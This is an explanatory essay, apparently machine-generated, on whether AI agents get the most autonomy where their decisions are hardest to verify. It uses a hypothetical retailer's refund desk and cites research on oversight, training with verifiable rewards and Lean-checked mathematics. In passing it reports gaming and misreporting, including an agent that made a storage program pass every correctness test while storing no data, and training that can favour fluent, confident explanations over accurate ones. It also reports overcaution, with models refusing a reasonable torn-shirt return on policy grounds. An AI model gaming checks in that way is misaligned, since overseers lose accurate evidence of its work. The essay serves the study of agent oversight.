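# Do AI agents gain autonomy where their decisions are hardest to verify?

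## What the claim says and how it can be tested

An AI agent is software that chooses its own steps towards a goal and uses tools to act, for example by running code, looking up an order or issuing a refund. Most current agents run on a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Organisations often adopt agents because their older software follows fixed rules, which fail on unusual cases.

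A common worry is that the unusual cases may also be the ones with no agreed right answer, the poorest records and the least competent reviewers. Agents would then have the most freedom where their mistakes are hardest to find. This worry combines several claims, and some of them could be true while others are false.

### Agents, workflows and exceptions

The usual alternative to an agent is a workflow, a process whose steps developers fix in code beforehand. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes the two by whether the model or the code directs the process. A workflow can still contain a language model. For example, a model might sort incoming emails into refund requests and technical questions, which fixed code then handles. The difference matters for testing because developers can list every path through a workflow, whereas *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026)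 points out that nobody can list all the action sequences of a system built for flexibility.

Research on office automation calls the unusual cases exceptions. Strong and Miller (1995), in *Exceptions and Exception Handling in Computerized Information Processes*, examined how a large company filled its orders, and defined exceptions as cases that computer systems cannot process correctly without manual intervention. These include missing information, requests to depart from standard procedure, and situations that the system's designers never planned for. The definition is broader than "error" and does not require exceptions to be rare. Staff at the company routinely corrected the computer's choice of plant for an order before the order went out, and each order they corrected was an exception.

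*Exceptions in Business Processes in Relation to Operational Performance* (2017) distinguishes expected exceptions, which the organisation's written model of the process describes, from unexpected ones, which follow a path that the model does not contain. An organisation can prepare procedures and checks for expected exceptions. Unexpected exceptions often belong to the long tail, the many kinds of case that are each rare but together make up a noticeable share of the work.

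### A refund desk

An imaginary retailer receives 10,000 refund requests a month. Fixed rules settle 9,500 of them. In those cases, the customer returned the item on time and the warehouse scanned it, so the software pays. An agent decides the other 500, which fit no rule. It can read the customer's messages, look at photographs and past orders, and then pay, refuse or escalate the case to a person.

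One of the 500 might resemble a case that DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral gave to both people and language models in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025). A shirt company accepts returns only in original condition, and a customer wants to return a shirt that arrived torn. Of the human participants, 72.7% would process the return, while the models mostly refused on the grounds that the policy did not allow it.

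Verifying a decision means finding out whether it was a good one. The retailer could verify its agent's decision in such a case using a test, a later outcome, a reviewer's judgement or a reference answer, which is the answer that counts as correct when someone scores the decision. A reviewer is the person or AI model that judges what the agent did, before or after the action takes effect. Reviewers usually depend on the log, the stored record of what the agent saw, did and gave as its reasons.

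These sources of evidence help check different things. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, separates the transcript of an attempt from its outcome, meaning the state of the world afterwards. If an agent writes "your refund is on its way", the transcript will include that message, but only the payment database shows whether the money moved. The guide's example of an automatic test for a refund agent looks for an identity check, a processed refund of no more than 100, a confirmation message and a resolved ticket, and uses a second model to grade the agent's empathy. All of this can be checked, but none of it establishes that the customer should have received the refund, because whoever wrote the test had already decided that.

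Anthropic's standard for a good test case is that two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict. The torn shirt case falls well short of that among ordinary people. Since 72.7% of participants took one side, two picked at random would agree about 60% of the time (0.727² + 0.273²), compared with 50% if they had answered by coin toss. The participants were not refund managers, who might agree more. The retailer could also decide that it pays for shirts that arrive torn, which would give the case a reference answer. Some cases therefore lack a reference answer only because management has not yet made a decision.

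### Rare, complex, hard to write a rule for, hard to check

The word "unusual" covers four properties, and the claim depends on how often they occur together. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists eleven characteristics of a task that someone might hand to an agent, with separate entries for complexity, uncertainty, verifiability, reversibility and subjectivity. A mathematical proof can be very complex and still easy to verify, while judging even a simple logo design may be a matter of taste. The list does not include how often a task comes up.

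Refund cases differ in how rare, complex and verifiable they are. A parcel that went to a street with two official spellings is a rare case, but one call to the courier settles it. A dispute over six overlapping orders and two discount codes is complex, but an accountant can check the sum. "It was broken when I opened the box" is a common and simple complaint, and often nobody will ever know whether it is true.

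People most easily confuse being hard to write a rule for with being hard to check. A rule has to give the right answer in advance for every case it covers, from the facts available at the time, whereas a check has to recognise a right answer in one case afterwards, perhaps with new facts. The misdelivered parcel is hard to write a rule for but easy to check. If "exception" meant "case that is hard to check", the claim would be true by definition, and evidence could not test it. A fair test has to sort cases into exceptions and routine first, and then measure separately how hard each is to verify.

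### The parts of the claim

Four statements have to hold together, and for the same decisions:

1. Organisations adopt agents for exceptions. At the refund desk this is true by construction. Elsewhere it would fail if agents mostly did routine work that a script could also do.
2. Exceptions are rare. What counts is how often each kind of exception comes up, because 500 requests a month is plenty of experience if most of them are torn shirts and very little if they are 400 different problems.
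3. Reference answers, logs and reviewers are weaker for exceptions than for routine cases.
4. Agents meet less supervision on exceptions. This would fail if the agent escalated the hard requests, or if managers approved its answers to them before any money moved.

The third statement contains three separate claims, and *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives a reason to treat logs separately from the rest. It describes a "reduced-supervision paradox", in which an agent becomes more useful as people stop watching it, but holding anyone to account then depends more on the permissions, records and checks around it. Shi and DiFranzo read 63 public papers and documents about agents and counted which safeguards each one made clearly visible. Monitoring records were clear in 37, the points at which a person or policy could stop the agent in 6, and a validator independent of the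 agent in 4. An agent's actions can therefore be logged in detail with very little independent judgement applied to them. The count covers only public material, so companies may have controls that they do not describe. Shi and DiFranzo also did not compare unusual decisions with routine ones, so their result does not show whether safeguards are weaker for unusual decisions.

Reviewers can also lose skill. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), on AI in software engineering, warns that automation can leave people with the rare and difficult cases while taking away the routine practice they need to handle them. Refund staff who no longer see the 9,500 ordinary requests may forget what an ordinary request looks like.

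It also helps to keep the third and fourth statements from standing in for each other. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, defines a "verifiability gap" for a single decision:

gap = max(0, verification required − verification available)

The more authority an organisation gives an agent, the more verification the agent's decisions require. The verification available depends on the evidence the organisation kept. The gap between the verification required and the verification available can grow because the agent gained authority or because the organisation kept less evidence. A large gap on exceptions would therefore not show that agents have more authority there, because limited evidence alone could produce it.

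Han mainly argues that an agent's autonomy is defensible only where enough evidence survives to explain and reconstruct its decisions. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, likewise propose that a team should reject an agent when nobody can verify the outcomes, even if the task otherwise suits one. These are rules about what organisations should do, so they count against the claim only if organisations follow them.

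### Three senses of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. It treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, since a very capable agent can still be required to ask before every action. User involvement takes several forms, so an agent can be free in one respect and restricted in another. It may choose its own steps, act without anyone's approval, or run unattended for a long time. The last of these is close to the older meaning of autonomy in robotics.

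Arora and colleagues illustrate the difference between the first two with a hypothetical agent that prepares hospital patients for discharge. The agent works out its own route through medical records, pharmacy data and insurers' systems, because nobody can predict the order of the steps. It may read charts and compare medication lists freely, but a clinician has to approve any instructions it drafts for the patient, and it may never sign a discharge order. So it has wide choice over its steps but little freedom to act without approval. Feng and colleagues describe nearly the reverse, an agent that can only use a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day.

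The last two senses also need separate measurements, because a user can turn off every approval in a session that lasts less than a minute. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's agents, reports that the median stretch of uninterrupted work by its coding agent, Claude Code, lasted about 45 seconds. It also reports that new users let the agent run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

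At the refund desk, the answer depends on which sense of autonomy is used. The rules that settle the 9,500 ordinary requests leave no choice of steps, so if autonomy means choosing steps, the agent has more of it on the exceptions simply because of how the retailer divided the work. If autonomy means acting without approval, the agent can at most match the rules, which issue refunds with no approval and nobody watching. If managers sign off its larger refunds, the exceptions get more supervision per case than the routine requests do. However, someone examined the rules once beforehand, and that examination covers every request they settle. For the agent's 500 cases, it is more informative to compare the agent with the employees who decided such cases before, and to compare its own easy decisions with its difficult ones.

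### Between fields and within one process

People who disagree about the claim are sometimes comparing different things. Some compare fields of work, such as coding and handling insurance claims. Anthropic says software is comparatively easy to test because one can run the code and see whether it works, while checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort and slow the growth of trust. Others compare routine cases with exceptions within a single process.

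Comparing fields can give the opposite answer to comparing cases within one field. Suppose software firms let agents make nine in ten changes without approval, while insurers let them settle only one in ten cases that way. Across the two fields, agents would have more autonomy where decisions are easier to check, so the claim would look wrong. But the insurers' one in ten might be the unusual cases that no rule covers, while clerks still approve the ordinary ones. Within insurance, the claim would then be right. Industry averages therefore can't show which cases agents decide alone within an industry, and results from one company can't be generalized to the whole economy.

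### How strong the claim is, and what would refute it

The claim also comes in three strengths.

| Version | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The harder a decision is to verify, the more autonomy the agent has, in every case | A clear class of decisions that are easy to verify and that agents make freely, or one that is hard to verify and that people keep for themselves |
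| Tendency | Agents act freely on a larger share of hard-to-verify decisions than of easy ones | A representative sample in which the share is equal or smaller |
| Occasional | Some decisions combine high autonomy with weak verification | A thorough search that finds none |

Suppose an audit of the retailer's 500 exceptions finds 150 that are hard to verify and 350 that are easy. The agent decided 60 of the hard ones (40%) and 340 of the easy ones (97%) without approval. The exact version of the claim fails because the agent was free on hundreds of easy cases. The tendency version also fails because the hard cases got more supervision. The occasional version holds because the agent made 60 decisions a month that nobody approved and nobody can easily verify. If the agent had instead decided 97% of the hard cases and 40% of the easy ones without approval, the tendency version would have held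 for this desk, but the exact version would still have failed.

One counterexample refutes the exact version of the claim. The tendency version takes more care to test because it covers three senses of autonomy at two levels of comparison. That makes six claims, and evidence against one doesn't refute the other five. For instance, an industry survey showing that agents run longest in software compares how long they run unattended in different fields, but it doesn't show whether an insurer's agent needs approval for the most unusual insurance claims.

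The occasional version of the claim is almost impossible to refute, so learning that it is true is of little use. It is more useful to ask how many such decisions there are and how much harm a wrong one does. A retailer may reasonably accept sixty doubtful shirt refunds a month as a small expense, but the same number of doubtful hospital discharges would be intolerable, even if the agent had the same freedom and its decisions were equally hard to check.

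## The view that flexibility and weak checking have the same cause

The strongest argument for the claim is that agents and weak checking occur together because both result from the lack of a rule. If nobody can write down how to decide a case, ordinary software cannot decide it, so the organisation uses an agent. The organisation also has no rule to check the agent's decision against.

### Which work goes to agents

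OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* (2025) supports the first half of this argument. It advises teams to prioritise work that has "previously resisted automation", and describes three kinds:

- complex decisions that involve judgement or exceptions, such as approving refunds in customer service
- work whose rules have become so extensive that updating them is expensive or error-prone, such as reviewing suppliers' security
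- work that depends on interpreting documents or talking to people, such as processing a home insurance claim

OpenAI says that ordinary rule-based software may be enough for work that does not clearly suit an agent. In its guide's example of payment fraud, a rules engine works through a checklist, while an agent can spot suspicious activity even when a payment breaks no clear rule. A company would want an agent for those payments, and its own rules could not confirm that the agent was right.

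The guide also recommends handing control to a person when the agent keeps failing, for example because it cannot work out what a customer wants, or when it is about to do something risky, such as authorising a large refund. It recommends overseeing risky actions "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". Neither condition depends on how hard the decision is to check, so an agent that confidently pays a small refund in a case that no rule covers would not trigger a handover. If managers can check only the easy refunds, a good record on those might also give them unwarranted confidence in the agent and lead them to stop requiring approval for the hard ones.

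### The argument step by step

The full argument has five steps:

1. If someone can state a rule that settles a type of case correctly, the organisation builds that rule into ordinary software.
2. The agent therefore gets the cases that have no stated rule.
3. A reference answer comes either from a stated rule or from many similar past cases whose right answers are known.
4. The agent's cases have no stated rule, and they are too unusual to have many similar predecessors.
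5. So the agent's cases have no reference answers, and the missing rule that sent them to the agent is also what makes them hard to check.

Suppose a customer of the imaginary retailer buys three suitcases as a set for $240. A wheel breaks on the first trip, and she wants to return that suitcase and keep the other two. The retailer's rules cover only single items and complete sets, so the software passes her request to the agent. The refund could be $80, a third of the price, or $40, because the two suitcases she is keeping would have cost $200 on their own. The agent pays $80. A manager checking this decision has no rule to apply and finds no earlier request like it, so she can only read the agent's explanation and decide whether it sounds reasonable.

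Tests of customer service agents often depend on stated rules in the way step 3 describes. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, wrote a policy for an imaginary shop and 115 customer requests. They scored an agent by checking whether the shop's database after each conversation matched the single correct final state. To ensure there was only one, they ran trial conversations and rewrote the customer's instructions until they were certain no ambiguity remained. That editing would have removed the suitcase request or added a rule to settle it.

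Step 4 holds only if the agent's cases are both rare and hard to write a rule for, and only field data can show whether they are. Even a long record might not be enough to check the agent, because, as *Reality Is the Final Verifier* points out, a system that learns from people's past judgements could match all of them and still differ from people on new cases.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

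The manager might still be able to judge the suitcase refund from experience. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) suggests that automation erodes that experience too. It examines industrial plants and aircraft in which a computer handles normal running and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong. Designers may regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but still leave them with whatever tasks the designers cannot think how to automate. These tasks can be an arbitrary collection, and designers may have given little thought to supporting the people who do them.

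Taking over requires skills that fade without use. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions. After a period of only watching, they may make it swing above and below the target as a beginner would, just when a fault calls for more skill than usual. Their knowledge of the plant also fades, because people recall best what they use often. They gain it only by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had learnt by running the process manually, and that later generations would lack that background. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for this, which is impossible in an emergency.

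Even highly motivated people can watch a computer display attentively for only about half an hour if little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the computer instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can require operators to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge then asked what the operator should compare the computer's decisions with. If designers can fully specify a decision, the computer can make it faster than a person and consider more factors, so the operator cannot check in real time that the computer followed its rules. The operator can only judge whether the decision seems acceptable. But if the designers chose a computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for judging the decision, and Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

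Bainbridge's conclusion that the checker's task is impossible applies here only if the agent's judgement is better than the manager's, which may not be true of a refund agent. The retailer used an agent because its rules were inadequate, and its staff may still be able to judge the results. The manager can do the suitcase sums herself. Bainbridge's point about speed also applies to decisions that follow explicit rules, so cases without rules are not the only ones that are hard to check in real time. She also concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, and a refund can usually wait until the next day.

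The argument about lost practice applies more directly. In Bainbridge's plants, people handled the cases left over from automation, but at the refund desk the agent handles those too and people get only what it escalates, so staff lose practice on most of the unusual requests as well as the ordinary ones. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand briefly each shift, or else having them practise on a simulator, although nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because people rarely have to step in.

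### The argument applied to AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's reasoning to AI agents and argue that automation leaves people least prepared for the cases where oversight matters most, including rare events. They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads fluently, training can favour confident, simplified explanations, which make careful review less likely. At the refund desk, the manager's approval of the $80 refund could be recorded as the correct answer for later cases, even though she had no way to check it.

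Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise during a multi-step plan. This is a good reason to expect reviewing an agent's actions to be tiring, but it does not show that reviewers do worse on unusual decisions than on routine ones. Showing that would require experiments.

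*Reality Is the Final Verifier* reaches a similar conclusion from software engineering. Developers test a program against written requirements and assumptions about the conditions in which it will run. The paper calls the difference between the written requirements and what people want a "requirement gap", and the difference between the assumed and real conditions a "model gap". In one example, an agent asked to speed up a data storage program made it six times faster. The new version passed every correctness test but did not store the data. The test values were predictable, so the program could regenerate them on request. Nobody had written down that the program must keep whatever its users give it, which was a requirement gap. The test data was predictable and real data is not, which was a model gap. A mathematical proof would not have closed either gap, because a proof takes the requirements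 and assumptions as given. Extra AI reviewers may miss the same omissions if they work from the same documents.

The paper predicts that more capable agents may resolve common, well-documented gaps on their own. The gaps that remain would tend to involve rare conditions, knowledge specific to one organisation, and complex interactions missing from existing data. For example, an agent might learn how a company normally deletes files, but not whether they should stay deleted after someone restores a backup. Finding each further gap may take more effort. This is very close to the claim that agents' remaining mistakes are in the cases that are hardest to check, but it is a forecast, and the paper calls for research to test it.

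### Where the steps are weak

Step 2 assumes that agents get only cases without a stated rule, but in OpenAI's example of security reviews, the rules exist and are too expensive to maintain. An expert could use those rules to check a sample of the agent's reviews. An insurance claim may also fall under a clear rule, and the insurer may need an agent only because the facts are in letters and photographs.

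Step 3 overlooks people as a source of reference answers. They can often recognise a right answer without being able to state a rule, which economists call Polanyi's paradox. Autor's *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* describes how computer scientists try to overcome it by building machines that infer rules from human examples, including rules that people apply without explicitly understanding them. Work can therefore be hard to program by traditional methods even though the people who do it can judge the results. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* also notes that people often find it easier to judge a concrete case than to state the general rule. A manager might realise that large refunds need human approval only after an agent has processed its first four-figure refund.

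DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues found that people can largely agree on an answer even when it contradicts the written rule. When a friend had set a limit of $10 for flour, 92.3% of participants would still buy it at $10.01. When a family's income was one dollar too high for welfare benefits, 79.1% would approve the benefits. Fewer participants, 59.6%, would approve a delivery 0.01 miles outside the permitted radius. A tester can compare an agent's answers with those of laypeople, although the majority can be wrong.

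The same study suggests that past cases can be useful even if they are not very similar to the new one. The researchers trained versions of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, each on 50 human answers, with explanations, to a single scenario. In scenarios they had not trained on, these versions' refusal rates differed from people's by an average of 23.6 percentage points, compared with 42.6 for the original model. That difference is still large, and matching how often people refuse is easier than getting each case right.

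Someone in the organisation may also know a rule that no document contains. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) simulates a manager at an online retailer who has hired a developer to write the policy for a customer service agent. Most of the rules are in company records, but a few, including some on refunds, "live only in your head", according to the simulated manager's instructions. The developer can learn them only by asking. The suitcase refund might be similar, since whoever priced the set may know exactly how to divide the price.

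A later outcome can reveal an error that nobody could have recognised at the time. For example, the manufacturer might inspect the returned suitcase and find that someone had sawn the wheel off. But outcomes reveal some errors more often than others. Customers may complain if they are wrongly refused a refund, but they have no reason to complain if they wrongly get one. An agent that is too generous would therefore look better than one that is too strict if complaints were the only measure.

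Step 1 is also doubtful, because organisations do not automate every rule that someone could state. *Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares two ways of writing laws. Rules typically cost more to create, while standards, which leave more to judgement, tend to cost more to apply. In a shop, "refunds within 30 days" is a rule and "refunds where fair" is a standard. Suppose a rule for broken sets would cost the retailer $2,000 a year to build and maintain, and deciding without it costs an extra $10 per request. The rule saves money only above 200 requests a year. If there were only 20, the retailer would leave the decisions to the agent, even if the manager could state the right answer in one sentence. Bainbridge similarly observed that people in industry kept some tasks because the value of the product did not justify automating them. A missing rule can therefore mean that there are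 too few cases to justify its cost, and the manager could still check the agent's answer.

Costs could also lead companies to use agents where checking is weak, even if the two have no shared cause. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy where computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating work, while human time limits how cheaply anyone can verify it. Their "Runaway Risk Zone" is work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. They expect companies to use agents there anyway, because the companies keep the gains while others bear part of the risk. But their model treats the two costs separately, so some work is cheap both to automate and to verify. They say the first widely adopted AI systems were used for such work, since people could check a chat reply or a short piece of code in seconds.

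### Cases with several defensible answers

The argument is most convincing when informed people disagree and no later fact would settle the matter. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) uses 40 return requests built around ambiguities in Amazon's returns policy. For example, the policy accepts items in "unused condition", but people can reasonably disagree about what counts as unused. The researchers paired each request with ten simulated customers and gave the resulting 400 scenarios to four language models. Possible outcomes included a full refund, a partial refund, a replacement and a refusal.

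All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of scenarios, and in 13.3% each reached a different one. Some of this disagreement came from inconsistency within each model. When the researchers repeated a sample of scenarios, two runs of the same model matched between 28.6% and 69.5% of the time, depending on the model. Two human annotators, who judged ten of the requests without seeing any model's answer, also disagreed substantially about which outcomes were plausible.

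Borkakoty and colleagues designed every request to be ambiguous, so their results cannot show how often a real shop receives an ambiguous request. When they gave the agent a fixed rule for each ambiguity, its average score for following the policy rose by 0.26 on a five-point scale. A company can settle such a case by choosing a rule, as with the torn shirt. But if several rules were defensible, comparing the agent's decision with the reference answer shows only whether the agent followed the company's choice.

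## The view that autonomy goes where results can be checked

The opposite view is that agents gain autonomy mainly where someone can check what they produce. This could happen because AI developers can most easily train agents on tasks that a computer can score, so the most capable agents appear there first. Organisations can also more easily trust agents with work where mistakes show up quickly. If both reasons hold, high autonomy and weak checking would rarely occur together, and it would be false that agents tend to gain autonomy where their decisions are hardest to verify.

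### Verifier's law

In July 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He called this "verifier's law" and added that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

Wei began from the fact that solving a problem and checking its answer can take very different amounts of work. A sudoku takes a long time to solve because the solver has to try many candidates, but anyone can check a completed grid quickly. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it.

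He listed five properties that make a task suitable for training AI:

- everyone agrees what a good solution is
- a check takes a few seconds
- many checks can run at the same time
- the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution
- the check can rank solutions, instead of only passing or failing them

The refund for three suitcases sold as a set has no agreed correct amount, since $40 and $80 are both defensible. A fast automatic check therefore has nothing to compare the agent's decision with.

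People can make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand. Reading code line by line is tedious, but a programmer who has written enough test cases can check any proposed solution quickly. Similarly, the retailer could decide now how to divide the price of a set.

As evidence for the law, Wei pointed out that most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models, are easy to verify, and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also said that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include few tasks that are hard to check, so they cannot show how AI does on such tasks. The way developers train models is better evidence.

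### How training with verifiable rewards works

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. When the rewards are verifiable, the score comes from a program or a known answer, and nobody has to give an opinion on each attempt. A typical version has five steps:

1. Developers collect tasks and attach an automatic check to each one, such as a set of tests for a computer program or the known answer to a mathematics problem.
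2. The model makes several attempts at each task. One attempt by an agent may include dozens of steps, such as searching files, editing code and running it.
3. The check scores the final result of each attempt, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
4. The training algorithm compares each score with the average for that task. It then adjusts the model so that the steps in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts become less likely.
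5. The developers repeat the process across many tasks.

Suppose a model tries to fix a bug eight times and two attempts pass. The average score is 0.25, so each pass counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all eight attempts had passed, or all eight had failed, every score would have equalled the average and the model would have learnt nothing from the task. Developers therefore need tasks the model can already solve some of the time.

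Because the check covers only the result, nobody has to write down how to fix the bug, and the model can learn to choose its own steps, which is the first of the three senses of autonomy. This kind of training therefore produces agents for work that has no written rules, as long as somebody can write a test for the outcome.

Training on the suitcase refund would be much harder. A reviewer who judges such refunds correctly 60% of the time would pass 60% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, a difference of 20 percentage points, compared with 100 for a perfect check. More attempts would average out her random mistakes, but not her consistent ones, such as favoring fluent explanations.

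She would also be slow. Eight attempts at each of 10,000 tasks means 80,000 checks. A computer that takes one second per check would finish in about 22 hours. The reviewer, at ten minutes per check, would need more than 13,000 hours, or over six years of full-time work.

Training with automatic checks can also teach a model the wrong thing, because the model learns whatever passes. Such training would have rewarded the storage program that passed every correctness test without storing any data, and answer keys can contain errors. So verifier's law predicts that agents will become good at passing checks, which is the same as doing the work well only if the checks are good.

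### Writing the rule, producing the answer and checking it

The previous section's argument was that if nobody can write the rule, nobody can check the answer. The training method shows that this doesn't follow. Writing a rule that works for every case of a certain kind, producing the right answer in one case, and checking someone else's answer are three separate tasks. Each can be easy or hard, and all eight combinations exist.

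| Writing the rule | Producing the answer | Checking the answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Easy | Easy | Refunding an item that the warehouse scanned within 30 days |
| Easy | Easy | Hard | Making a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two huge primes, when the checker sees only the number |
| Easy | Hard | Easy | Finding the two 1,000-digit primes that someone multiplied together |
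| Easy | Hard | Hard | Finding the best opening move in chess |
| Hard | Easy | Easy | Saying whether a photograph shows a suitcase |
| Hard | Easy | Hard | Saying, as the customer, whether the suitcase arrived broken |
| Hard | Hard | Easy | Proving an open mathematical conjecture in a form that a computer can check |
| Hard | Hard | Hard | Designing a diet that improves the health of a whole population |

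A rule can be easy to write but useless in practice. Anyone can describe how to find the two prime factors of a very large number by trying every possible divisor in turn, but no computer could finish. Cook (2024) points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that checking a proposed pair takes a split second. Internet security depends on this difference. Similarly, a chess program could in principle examine every continuation, but none can in practice, and confirming that an opening move is the best would be just as hard as finding it. In an example based on one of Wei's, anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether that helps the general population.

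Agents are most useful for tasks where the rule is hard to write and the answer is hard to find but easy to check, as with a mathematical proof. Ordinary software cannot do this work, people find it slow or impossible, and a wrong answer does little damage because the check catches it. The worry about agents whose decisions can't be verified applies to tasks where the rule is hard to write and the answer is also hard to check.

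### What Anthropic advises

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* supports both views. It recommends agents for open-ended problems in which nobody can predict the number of steps or fix a path in code. An appendix says that agents add the most value to tasks that need both conversation and action, have "clear success criteria", allow feedback and include meaningful human oversight. A task can easily fit both descriptions, since ease of checking is only part of the second and a result can be easy to check even when the steps to reach it are hard to specify in advance.

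Coding is the guide's clearest example and a large part of what agents do. Nobody knows in advance which files a change will affect, but automated tests can show whether the program works. The agent can then use failed tests to improve its next attempt. Anthropic adds that people must still review whether the change suits the wider system, something the tests may not cover.

Barry Zhang of Anthropic, one of the guide's two authors, applied the same reasoning in a talk summarised in AI Engineer's *How We Build Effective Agents*. He also warned that it is difficult to let an agent act alone when its errors would be serious and hard to detect. A company can restrict such an agent to reading data or have a person approve its actions, but either measure reduces the benefit of automation.

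The guide's other main example, customer support, fits less well. Anthropic says companies can measure success by whether the customer's problem was resolved, and that several firms charge only for resolved cases. But customers have no reason to complain about a refund that is too generous, so an overpayment for the suitcase would still count as a resolution.

Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, a later guide, recommends agents for incident response, data analysis, customer onboarding and software development, all of which can involve steps that can't be planned in advance. It mentions automated testing only for software development. A company that followed the advice about unpredictable steps but overlooked the advice about success criteria would end up with the agents critics worry about, whose decisions are hard to check. Guidance also can't show what companies actually do, which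 requires data on deployed agents.

### Mathematics in 2026

Research mathematics is a good test of whether an AI system can have great freedom and still have its work strongly checked. An open problem has no stated rule, no reference answer and few close precedents. If the argument for the claim is right, an AI system's work on such a problem should be nearly impossible to verify.

Mathematicians can check a proof of a new result, and computers can increasingly do it for them. Lean, a programming language from 2013, lets people write proofs as code. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) explains that a small trusted program called the kernel checks each proof, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. This eases what the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can verify every result that others build on.

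On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They contained progress on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so OpenAI published results on roughly one in eleven. A refund agent that failed that often would be useless, but in mathematics people can discard the failures and keep the proofs, as long as they can tell which are which.

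OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average effort per result at the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The company released only ten summaries of the model's reasoning. A reader can check a finished proof without knowing how the model found it, whereas someone auditing refunds would need a much fuller log.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release, none of which had Lean code. Retraction Watch traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

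The withdrawals are only weak evidence that the Lean proofs are more reliable. Since 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, a single error had a better than even chance of falling among them by luck alone. The stronger reason to trust the Lean proofs is how the kernel checks them.

Lean's kernel can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but a person has to confirm that this is the statement the mathematicians meant. Xena gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A programmer might write this for Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and the statement would then be false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement as valid code, although no proof of it could pass. A statement that was accidentally too easy would do more harm, because it could have a correct proof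 that settled nothing of interest.

Xena counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI presents one paper as a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from that paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered every main theorem. For these papers, readers have a computer-checked proof of only part of the work and have to verify the rest in the traditional way.

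Checking the statement can take a lot of work. When the company Axiom produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a very long theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, the statement depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups. Even so, an expert needs to read only those 5,600 lines to know what the proof shows, and they are a small part of the more than 250,000 lines that the statement's file draws on.

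People also keep responsibility for the result. In an earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI said that a model had generated the arguments, while its staff helped formalize the proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness.

The mathematics example refutes the exact version of the claim. The model chose its own steps on rare, complex problems that no rule covered, and people could check many of the results more rigorously than most office decisions. The example also weakens the argument that reference answers come only from a stated rule or many similar past cases, because Lean can check a proof without either. But proofs are unusual because their correctness depends only on the text. A wrong proof on a website also harms few people while others look for the mistake, whereas a wrong hospital discharge may harm the patient before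 anyone finds the error.

### Is checking easier than producing?

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people want), argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that checking work is not generally easier than producing it. If checking were nearly always easier, organisations could safely hand over almost any task.

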